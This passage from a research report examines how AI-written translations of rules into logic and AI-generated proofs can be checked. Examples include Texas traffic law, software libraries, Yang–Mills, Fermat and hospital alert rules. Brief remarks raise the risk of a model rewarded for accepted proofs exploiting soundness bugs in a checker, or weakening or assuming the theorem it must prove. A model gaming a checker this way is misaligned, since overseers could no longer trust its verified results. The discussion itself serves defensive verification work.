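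All these figures measure agreement, not correctness. Claude located the fault in the first formula in only 25 per cent of its traffic diagnoses and 32 per cent of its wildlife ones. In the other cases, the system repaired the description or the second formula and left the rule unchanged. Much of the gain therefore came from repairing the check, which saves reviewers from some false alarms but doesn't make the rule more accurate.

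### How well agreement predicts meaning

To estimate how often agreeing rules had changed in meaning, the researchers used a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It compared each original rule with the English description of its formula, in both directions. A program then sorted the results into six categories, two of which, "unrelated" and "contradiction", counted as drift. Across all the repair methods, 16.2 per cent of agreeing rules showed drift, compared with 28.7 per cent of the rest. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that agreement predicts a faithful translation but does not guarantee one.

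The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose those two categories because they separated passing rules from failing ones, so some gap was bound to appear. They did not count "weakened" descriptions, which require less than the original. The faulty school bus rule belongs in this category, which was about as common among passing rules (10.7 per cent) as among the rest (9.7 per cent). By this measure, passing the round trip is almost no evidence that a rule has kept all its requirements.

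The measure is also very noisy. The small model was not trained for legal text, its ratings are easily skewed by shared words, and it often treats a wordy description as a stricter rule. It rated only 42 per cent of agreeing rules as equivalent to their descriptions, barely more than the 38 per cent for the other rules. The figure of 16 per cent is therefore not an error rate, and the share of agreeing rules with drift could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if only contradictions count, to 58 per cent, if everything not rated equivalent counts.

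The same measure suggests that repair did little to correct drift in meaning. When each model diagnosed its own translations, the number of agreeing rules rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, counting each model's attempt separately. The number with apparent drift fell only from 86 to 80 of the 453.

In a small human evaluation described in an appendix, one of the researchers, trained in formal methods, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without seeing the solver's results. He judged 13 of the 14 formulas that passed to be faithful, and 8 of the 11 that failed. Each of the other four had one detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualifier, and he found none that badly distorted the law.

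So most of the failing rules in this sample were false alarms. The difference between the groups is in the expected direction, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. One of the 14 passing rules was flawed, so the true rate of flaws among passing rules could be as high as about 30 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The flaws may not be trivial, since the school bus error would also count as one wrong detail.

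### Rules that resisted repair

For 26 of the rules, there was at least one model for which none of the three repair methods worked. The researchers identify four recurring difficulties, illustrated here with invented examples.

The vocabulary may lack a necessary term. If it has no word for a divided road, the model may use "one-way road" in the first formula and "road with several lanes" in the second. Repeating the translation will not help until someone adds the term.

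A rule with nested conditions can have more than one meaning, depending on how the conditions are grouped. "Vehicles that are slow or oversized and on a hill must keep right" could apply to every slow vehicle or only to slow vehicles on hills.

Translation can turn an exception into a duty. For example, a rule may exempt drivers from signalling in a car park. If the description says that drivers in a car park proceed without signalling, the next formula may forbid them to signal.

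Some thresholds depend on another fact. If a speed limit is 70 miles per hour by day and 65 at night, the model may keep one number and drop the time of day.

The experiment also treated each rule as self-contained, but statutes refer to one another. One section may define a word used in another or suspend a duty imposed elsewhere, so a formula can match its sentence perfectly and still misstate the law. A translation check also cannot catch an agency that knowingly adopts a rule the law does not support.

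### Translating into two different languages

Amazon's service checks whether several independent translations agree, but they may all contain the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make shared mistakes less likely by having a model translate the same text into two formal languages.

One of their programming tasks is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 translations, eight made the same error of allowing −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong formula.

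The new method starts with ten ordinary translations and cuts them into fragments, such as "this number is smaller than the one before it". A program builds two small languages from the fragments. It cuts the formulas in different places for each language, so the same idea has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten formulas in each language, and the system accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

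Dai and colleagues compared this with the round trip and with choosing the most common translation. They counted a formula as correct if it accepted the correct outputs and rejected the outputs of buggy programs. The table averages the results for three set-ups using two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash.

| Method | Accepted formulas that were correct (easier / harder tasks) | Tasks with an accepted formula (easier / harder tasks) |
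|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 55% / 29% | 65% / 52% |
| Most common translation | 58% / 44% | 73% / 49% |
| Two languages | 67% / 58% | 30% / 9% |

The round-trip result supports the concern about the Texas experiment. Only 13 per cent of the harder tasks had a correct formula among the initial translations, yet the round trip accepted a formula for 52 per cent, so it must have accepted only wrong formulas for at least 39 per cent of the harder tasks. Stronger models translating traffic law may do much better, but the round trip still has the flaw that lets it accept wrong formulas.

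Using two languages gave more reliable results but left most tasks without an accepted formula. It reduced shared mistakes only modestly. On the easier tasks, when two formulas were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25 per cent of the time with one language and 22 per cent with two. On the harder tasks, the figure fell from 10 to 6 per cent.

The solver guarantees that the accepted formulas are equivalent to each other. Whether they match the original text still depends on the model, which wrote both formulas from the same starting fragments. At least a third of the accepted formulas failed the researchers' test of correctness. A person has to handle the tasks that the system rejects.

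### Strict enough to enforce, weak enough to rely on

Some uses of a rule do not require an exact translation. A formula is safe to enforce if the original rule allows everything the formula allows. For example, a self-driving car that stops for every flashing school bus obeys the traffic rule, although it sometimes stops unnecessarily.

Someone who relies on other people to obey the rule needs the opposite. A crossing guard can safely assume that drivers must stop when the bus is on their own side, because the original rule requires at least that. This assumption is the mistranslated rule from the earlier example, so that rule is safe to rely on even though it would be dangerous to enforce.

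In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) aim for these one-sided guarantees instead of an exact match. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them by strictness. Starting from the strictest, the system considers each looser formula, and the language model judges whether the extra situations that formula allows would still comply with the original sentence.

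For the school bus, the strictest candidate might be "always stop". The system moves from there to the correct rule, which allows drivers to pass a bus across a divided road, because the sentence permits this. It does not move on to the mistranslated rule, which would also allow them to pass across an undivided road, because the sentence forbids that.

A wrong "no" from the model makes the resulting formula stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. Only a wrong "yes" can let a violation through. The researchers proved, with a proof checked in Lean, that the chosen formula is strict enough if every "yes" is correct. A similar search in the opposite direction finds formulas that are safe to rely on.

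Running both searches can show where a sentence is unclear. In one example, a policy requires all requests to a payment service to be authenticated, in a setting that calls for two independent layers of protection. Security certificates combined with either a signed token or an approved network address are strict enough to enforce. But a customer can rely only on the certificates, because the policy doesn't name the other layer. This gap is a reason to ask whoever wrote the policy whether some other kind of protection would also be acceptable.

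The researchers, both at Amazon Web Services, tested the system on 64 cloud safety rules. For 44 of these, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged every formula the system chose to be safe to enforce, although two were stricter than necessary. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five cases. That method would also have failed on a separate example, a rule that requires logging for every method in a web service. Under the intended reading, a service with no methods configured violates the rule. Seven of the ten candidates accepted such a service, including the four equivalent ones that formed the largest group.

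Zero failures in 20 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). In a larger test of 152 statements, a language model flagged 13 of the system's choices as suspect, and the researchers confirmed three as unsafe. In the other ten cases, no candidate was strict enough. The current software would have returned an inadequate formula in these cases, because it assumes that its strictest candidate is good enough, but the researchers count them as abstentions. On that basis, Acar and Goldweber report that at least 149 of the 152 choices were safe. "At most 149" would be more accurate, because nobody inspected the choices that the model had not flagged.

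The mathematical guarantee depends on the language model's yes-or-no judgments. In the smaller test, the model answered yes 30 times. A solver could check 23 of those answers against the expert's formulas, and 22 were right. The same model also wrote the candidates and flagged the suspect choices in the larger test, so one misunderstanding could affect every stage. A person still has to say whether the rule is meant to be enforced or relied on, and to answer any question the gap raises.

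### Sentences with more than one meaning

Sometimes the original sentence does not settle which formula is right. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system that finds such sentences by translating each requirement five times and using a solver to look for situations in which the translations differ.

They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and flagged 12 as ambiguous. One requirement sets an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL per minute, and another sets a limit of 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400, so both apply at exactly 200. A third requires the dialysis fluid to be "within 33 to 40°C" without specifying whether 33 and 40 are allowed. The solver reports the value in question, so an engineer knows what to clarify.

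The round trip would not reveal such a choice, because the later steps can reproduce whichever meaning the first formula expresses. In a separate test, all 64 requirements passed a round trip.

VERIMED then has the language model rewrite each ambiguous requirement until all five translations agree. This succeeded for all 12, but some of the rewrites changed the meaning. The original requirement for the blood-thinner pump specifies delivery "at the set rate or set volume", but the new version mentions only the rate. Another requirement prohibits starting the blood pump once the machine has confirmed that the dialyzer is empty. The new version says the pump cannot be "started or kept running", which adds a duty to stop it.

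The solver guarantees that any difference it reports between two formulas is real, but it does not show whether the sentence is ambiguous or the model has made a mistake. If all five translations adopt the same wrong meaning, it reports no difference. VERIMED gives the final wording to a user, who needs to compare it with the original because agreement among the new translations shows only that the model now interprets the text consistently.

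Even trained readers may not agree on what a text strictly implies. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether statements followed logically from clauses in real confidentiality agreements, and they agreed in 81 per cent of cases. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most readers would take this to include spoken information, but under the study's strict standard that conclusion requires an extra assumption that speech counts as one of those forms. The language models often added such assumptions even when the text did not support them, and a solver cannot check whether they are legitimate.

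A concrete case may be easier for a person to judge than a formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a system that translates short software requirements into formulas. It also translates each formula back into English, but then uses a language model to compare the result with the original clause by clause, which may reveal a missing condition. If two plausible formulas remain, Monty shows the programmer a case in which they differ, and the programmer decides what should happen. For the school bus, the question could be whether a driver must stop for a bus on the other side of an undivided road.

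With a small model, Monty raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set of requirements and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. A program with access to the correct formula answered the questions in place of a programmer, so these figures are for one who never makes a mistake.

### Testing a translation on worked cases

A developer can test the formal rules on cases where people have already worked out the right answers. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) did this with US tax forms. Language models translated each cell of a form into a small function, and a program compared the functions' results with human-written tax returns, cell by cell. When a cell was wrong, the model rewrote its function.

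The researchers then tested the finished programs on 51 separate returns written by accountants. GPT-6's programs got every cell of every return right. When GPT-6 calculated the returns directly, with access to web search, it got 66 per cent of them entirely right.

Unlike the round trip, this method can catch a condition that the model dropped at the start, if one of the cases depends on it. But the 51 returns covered only about 73 per cent of the branches in the rules. In a separate check, the researchers compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program, looking for any input that would give different answers. They proved 43 equivalent and found differences in seven. Six of the differences came from the model's errors, and one came from an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

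Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes. Officials have already turned the law into numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers, and Han and colleagues chose the forms partly because they need less interpretation. A team translating the Texas traffic code would first have to write its own test cases, including one with a school bus on the far side of an undivided road, and have a lawyer decide the right answer to each.

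## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written mathematics and software

A lawyer has to supply the right answers for a traffic code because the code exists only in ordinary language. Programmers already write in formal languages, and mathematicians define their terms precisely enough to state most theorems in one. In these two fields, a knowledge structure can establish that a model's result holds in every case, rather than only test samples of its work. People who distrust the model can check the proof themselves.

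### How a proof checker works

To use a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, someone first writes a statement in the checker's formal language. Each step of its proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. The checker's core, called the kernel, tests the steps mechanically.

A simple example is the statement that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k, so a proof must supply a whole number that gives n + 2 when doubled. If the writer supplies k + 1, the checker calculates that 2(k + 1) = 2k + 2 = n + 2 and accepts the proof. If the writer supplies k + 2, doubling it gives n + 4, so the checker rejects the proof.

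The kernel's only inputs are the statement and the proof, so its result is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model can try again. With Amazon's service, repeated attempts gave a wrong answer more chances to be approved. By contrast, a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time, provided the model cannot change the statement.

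### A sorting program that loses its data

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that each item in the output is at least as large as the one before it. The model could write a program that returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof is valid and the checker accepts it.

The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even that requirement needs careful wording when items repeat. The table shows which outputs for the list 3, 1, 3 satisfy three versions of the specification.

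| Output | In order | In order, and every input item appears | In order, with the same items the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

For a list of numbers, only one output satisfies the last version, but that version still sets no limit on how long the program may take. If the list contains customer records sorted by surname, that version also doesn't specify which of two Smiths comes first.

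*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) suggests that proof checkers remove the need for people to review code. In the sorting example, the developer doesn't have to read the program or its proof because of the checker, but she still has to read the specification, which contains the mistake.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Language models can now write machine-checked proofs for software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse.

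The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find bugs that make it crash. Fuzz testing cannot show that no bugs remain, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that each pass an input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

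The guarantee depends on a simplified model of the computer, in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It also depends on Linux behaving as the model describes. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and the proofs do not cover the library versions compiled for them. The proofs also do not cover errors that arise when several threads run at once, or parts of a library that the tests never call. However, the proofs are about the compiled instructions, so they do not rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

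OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the finished proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. By comparison, the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines.

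Claude therefore wrote about 900 times as much proof text as the seL4 team in a small fraction of the time. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, while the library proofs mostly establish that programs don't crash, which is a weaker result. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still be proved not to crash, unless the test included an assertion about the picture.

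In one case the project went further, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. Such standards exist because different computers have to read each other's files, but few programs have a specification this exact.

Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched bugs as it worked. Where it changed the code before completing the proof, the proof applies only to the patched version, so a company still running the old version cannot rely on the proof.

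### Where the specifications came from

OpenNET reports that the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into the project's 239 specifications. That was a sensible starting point because people were already using those tests to look for bugs, but the proofs don't cover any property the tests didn't check.

EconoTimes mentions no separate human review of the specifications. In a different project, Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that people should review the program that generates the specifications instead of every specification, so that the review work doesn't grow with the amount of code the models produce. If the library project followed that approach, one careful review of the converter could cover all 239 entry points. But a mistake in the converter could weaken all 239 specifications, so a cautious reviewer would also read a sample of them.

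Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and the previously unpublished parts of the software that the proofs depend on, and has invited others to verify the work. An outsider can rerun Rocq on a published proof without trusting Anthropic or Claude, but has to read the specification to find out whether it is strong enough.

Google DeepMind involved people more directly when it verified libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that writes the specifications under human guidance, while other agents search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification. One specified property is forward secrecy, so someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

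The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. At 100 lines an hour, an expert could read those 26,000 lines in about six and a half working weeks, while the proofs would take more than 30 years. For an assurance case, this is a large improvement over a language model's unreadable weights.

### What the Yang–Mills committee examined

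Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have relied on it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI presented an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that the pure form of the theory exists. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced that the physicist David Gross would chair a group of outside experts to interpret the result.

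Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version of the proof ran to 1,147 pages. Lean had already checked the logic of the formal version, so the experts could concentrate on its meaning. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the formal version's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether it agreed with the written version.

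By 25 November they had accepted the proof, but only after finding a problem with the theorem's statement. Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that is too weak may also be true of some other theory, just as a program that returns nothing satisfies the first sorting specification. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

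The experts also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of error, because it checks only whether each step is valid, so someone who knows the literature has to look for it.

Five leading experts spent several weeks on this review, and OpenAI had sent them further results. The committee had withheld everything while it checked, which caused much controversy. It still believes that a short delay is useful, so that a proof can appear with an explanation of what it establishes. But it decided that the physics community should set such a policy, and released the remaining material with a warning that nobody on the committee had yet assessed it.

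### Theorems that say less than the paper

Few AI-written proofs have a committee dedicated to checking them. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, examines what the accompanying code proves. In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13 per cent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

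One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and the blogger suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete. But a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

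That 13 per cent counts only the cases where the main theorem is missing entirely. Finding subtler mismatches would take a line-by-line comparison, which nobody has yet done systematically for these papers, although the blogger has no reason to expect failures. Formal checking does remove some ordinary mistakes. Three of the papers have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

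A mistake in a formal statement can make it false or too weak, and a false statement is much easier to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that applies to all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone who tries to prove it will eventually find the mistake. A statement that is too weak, like the first sorting specification, can be proved without revealing the mistake.

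For a famous theorem, a program can compare a new proof's statement of the theorem with one that experts have already checked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this comparison was done for a proof Claude agents wrote in just under two weeks, and that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a Lean file can declare new axioms, and a proof that assumed the theorem as an axiom would be worthless.

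Even running the check can be difficult. The proof is 13 million lines long, and the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the proof compiled only after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Some theorems do not yet have such a trusted statement. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library to understand the statement. The blogger has met nobody who claims to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

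He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But this reasoning does not help with a definition that is too broad, because letting in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

In software, the formal description can also fail to match the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise part of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. They welcome the bug-finding but point out that such a proof covers only the formal model of the code, so it doesn't cover any behaviour the model leaves out. They work for a verification company, which benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts, but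 the Yang–Mills review supports their point.

### Bugs in the checkers themselves

A proof checker is a program and can contain bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. The Xena post links to an August 2026 report of one in Lean's kernel. Kleppmann had written that getting an invalid proof past a checker was "virtually impossible", which now looks a little optimistic. The risk grows when developers reward language models for getting proofs accepted, because a model that makes millions of attempts may find a flaw that no person would have found.

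The usual remedy is to run the same proof through a separately written checker. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof found with Claude in November, which has more than 175,000 modules, passed two independent verifiers. A false proof is unlikely to pass every checker unless they share a flaw. For large proofs, this takes a lot of computing time but very little human work.

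Other faults lie in the software around a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzz testing a version of zlib that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The testing revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. According to an extract at jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered.

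This is good evidence that the proofs worked. It also shows why an assurance case has to list the unproved parts, since an attacker can exploit a flaw in the runtime just as well as one in the program.

### The argument for a mandatory verifier

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that neural networks need a symbolic verifier of this kind when people can state the rules exactly, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one, and breaking a rule has serious consequences. They give scheduling, product configuration and compliance checking as examples.

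The main test case is Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network trained on the puzzle, solved 98.3 per cent of grids with 31 to 42 digits filled in at the start, but only 3.2 per cent of harder grids with 17 to 34. The rules were the same, so the network had evidently not learned them in a form it could apply to the harder grids. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 per cent of the harder grids after generating 4,096 candidate answers for each.

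Kong and colleagues propose the same kind of loop as Zheng and colleagues, in which the errors the checker finds guide the model's next attempt, and they require every answer to go through the checker. For Sudoku, the checker tests every row, column and box of the completed grid, and a conventional solver takes over after a set number of failures, so no grid that breaks the rules can reach the user, however bad the network is.

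The Sudoku example is better evidence for the checker than for the network. By the paper's figures, a conventional solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, while the network needs about 10 milliseconds, so it would be faster to skip the network. A network is useful for reading a puzzle from a photograph, but if it misreads a digit, the solver will correctly solve a different puzzle from the one in the photograph.

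Kong and colleagues reply to four objections, including that larger models will eventually learn to follow the rules reliably. They answer this one with test scores, such as GPT-5's 33 per cent on a set of difficult Sudoku variants. This evidence is weak because GPT-5 is now far behind the best models. They also cite a proof that a neural network will be wrong on some inputs, but the proof does not show that such inputs are common.

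Their better reply is that even if a model is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a user cannot tell from that figure whether a particular answer is wrong, but she can find out by running a checker. Checking a Sudoku grid takes less than a microsecond, so there is little reason to skip it however good the model becomes. They would consider their thesis refuted if a purely neural system broke the rules in fewer than 1 per cent of unfamiliar cases, but this argument would still hold, because a user would not know which cases those were.

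Another objection is that a language model can call a solver when it needs one. Kong and colleagues accept this as a form of symbolic integration but list three ways it fails: the model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore the solver's result. A mandatory checker prevents the first and third failures but not wrong translation.

Critics also object that real rules are incomplete or conflicting. The researchers reply that checking some of the rules is better than checking none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates whether a compound is toxic. This is reasonable as long as nobody assumes a compound is safe because it passes.

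The last objection is that language models could verify the results themselves, or translate problems into logic so well that no separate verifier is needed. Kong and colleagues reply that a model acting as judge can still accept wrong answers, and that a model translating problems for a sound checker is an example of what they propose. Their reply supports using a checker, but it doesn't address any of the translation errors in the Texas experiment.

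They also apply the word "certified" too broadly. One of their examples, a system that writes and tests code, raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 80 to 91 per cent. But the model wrote the tests itself, and tests cover only some inputs. In their theorem-proving example, Lean checks every step, and the system proved 95 per cent of the problems in a standard set. When it fails, it produces no proof, which does much less harm than producing a wrong one.

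### Everyday tasks without an agreed specification

Many tasks people give a language model fail the first of the three conditions. There is no agreed formal statement of what makes a good meeting summary, a kind reply to a complaint, a clear explanation of a diagnosis or a fair mark for an essay. Two competent people can disagree about the result without either being wrong, so there is no single theorem to prove.

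Parts of such tasks have exact rules. A program can check that a summary names only people who appear in the transcript, or that a hospital rota never puts a nurse on two wards at once. But it cannot check whether the summary left out the most important decision. Whether the rota shares night shifts fairly depends on what the staff mean by fair, which they may have to negotiate before anyone can write it down.

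Ordinary business software has the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a checkout that accepts the same voucher twice can run without crashing and would satisfy the kind of property that Claude proved for the 123 libraries.

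The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model could also suggest the missing rule, for instance that each voucher works only once. But some shops let customers reuse a voucher, so the owner has to decide which rule the program should follow.

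## Hospital alert rules that stopped working

A rule can stop working without anyone editing it, even when people have agreed on it and a program applies it exactly. Hospitals have long seen this happen with clinical decision support, software they have used for decades that compares a patient's record with stored medical knowledge and advises the doctor. Most of it still consists of rules that display alerts, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*. Many of these rules are only a line or two long, so they ought to be among the easiest knowledge structures to assure.

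### A drug code that changed

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes overactive. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* found that 17.3 per cent of 1,306 patients who started long-term treatment had no thyroid test on record in the next 18 months. About a quarter of those tested developed a thyroid disorder.

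Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert to prevent such gaps. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe its logic, which amounts to:

remind the doctor if (drug code = 40) and (on the drug for at least a year) and (no thyroid test in the past year)

The number 40 was the record system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Its medical reasoning was still sound, but new amiodarone prescriptions no longer met the first condition.

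For a year the fault had no visible effect. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued, and new patients were not yet due for one. Then the number of reminders slowly fell as some of the patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it. By 2012, an overdue test would still trigger the reminder for a patient who had started in 2008, but not for one who had started in 2010, whose doctor would see the same screen as if the test were up to date.

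Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the alert to other researchers, and it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day:

remind the doctor if (drug code = 40 or 7099) and (on the drug for at least a year) and (no thyroid test in the past year)

To estimate how many reminders were lost, the researchers fitted a trend to the alert's daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends. The alert fired 23,519 times during the fault, when it should have fired about 33,293 times. It was still producing about seven in ten of its usual reminders, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the fault. The 9,774 missing reminders are not a count of missed tests, because one patient can trigger the same reminder several times and some doctors order the test without a reminder.

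In the shop's assurance case, the manager's signed review of the refund rule remained valid when a supplier updated the language model. A pharmacist's signed review of the amiodarone rule would have lost its value in November 2009, even though the rule's text had not changed. The hospital also needed evidence that code 40 still meant amiodarone, and needed to renew it whenever someone edited the drug list.

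### Three more faults at the same hospital

The researchers then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so both were always false and the reminder could never appear.

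This was hard to establish. Staff were supposed to log every edit, but the log showed no change to the rule since 2006. A software fault had also made the automatic record of edits unreliable, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule. An explicit rule is easy to audit only if the hospital keeps a reliable record of changes to it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade slightly tidied the code that processes reminders, and the system began to recommend mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a server restart caused an outside drug classification service to stop classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. The hospital's system then recommended antiplatelet drugs for heart patients who were already taking them.

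| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 missing | 39 months |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart patients | Classification service failed | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

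Doctors reported both surges of extra alerts almost immediately, while the missing alerts went unnoticed for years.

When a code or data feed behind an alert rule fails, the rule can miss alerts or raise false ones, depending on how it uses that information. The thyroid rule requires a drug to be present, so it gave no alert when the system failed to recognise the drug. The antiplatelet rule requires a drug to be absent, so the same kind of failure triggered false alerts. A hospital can predict these effects by checking what would happen if the code or data feed behind each condition failed. Conditions where a failure would suppress alerts need the closest monitoring, because doctors are unlikely to complain about a missing alert.

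### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw malfunctions at least once a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades to the record system, 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields, and 12 said someone had switched a rule on or off by mistake.

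The sample is small, and people who had dealt with malfunctions may have been keener to reply, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is nationally. Twenty-four officers had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine from ongoing testing and six from reports on the system's performance. Users mostly notice alerts that appear when they shouldn't, so these hospitals have probably missed some faults that stopped alerts from appearing. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

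Later work suggests that Boston was not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes similar patterns across organisations and record systems, with causes including updated codes, software upgrades and rules that were badly designed from the start. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also lists changes in clinical recommendations, working practices and hospital policy as causes.

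The amiodarone rule could go out of date in this way too. The Boston hospital wanted a thyroid test every year, but the Australian study cites guidelines that recommend one every six months. A hospital that adopted those guidelines would have to change the time limit in its rule, even if the drug code were correct.

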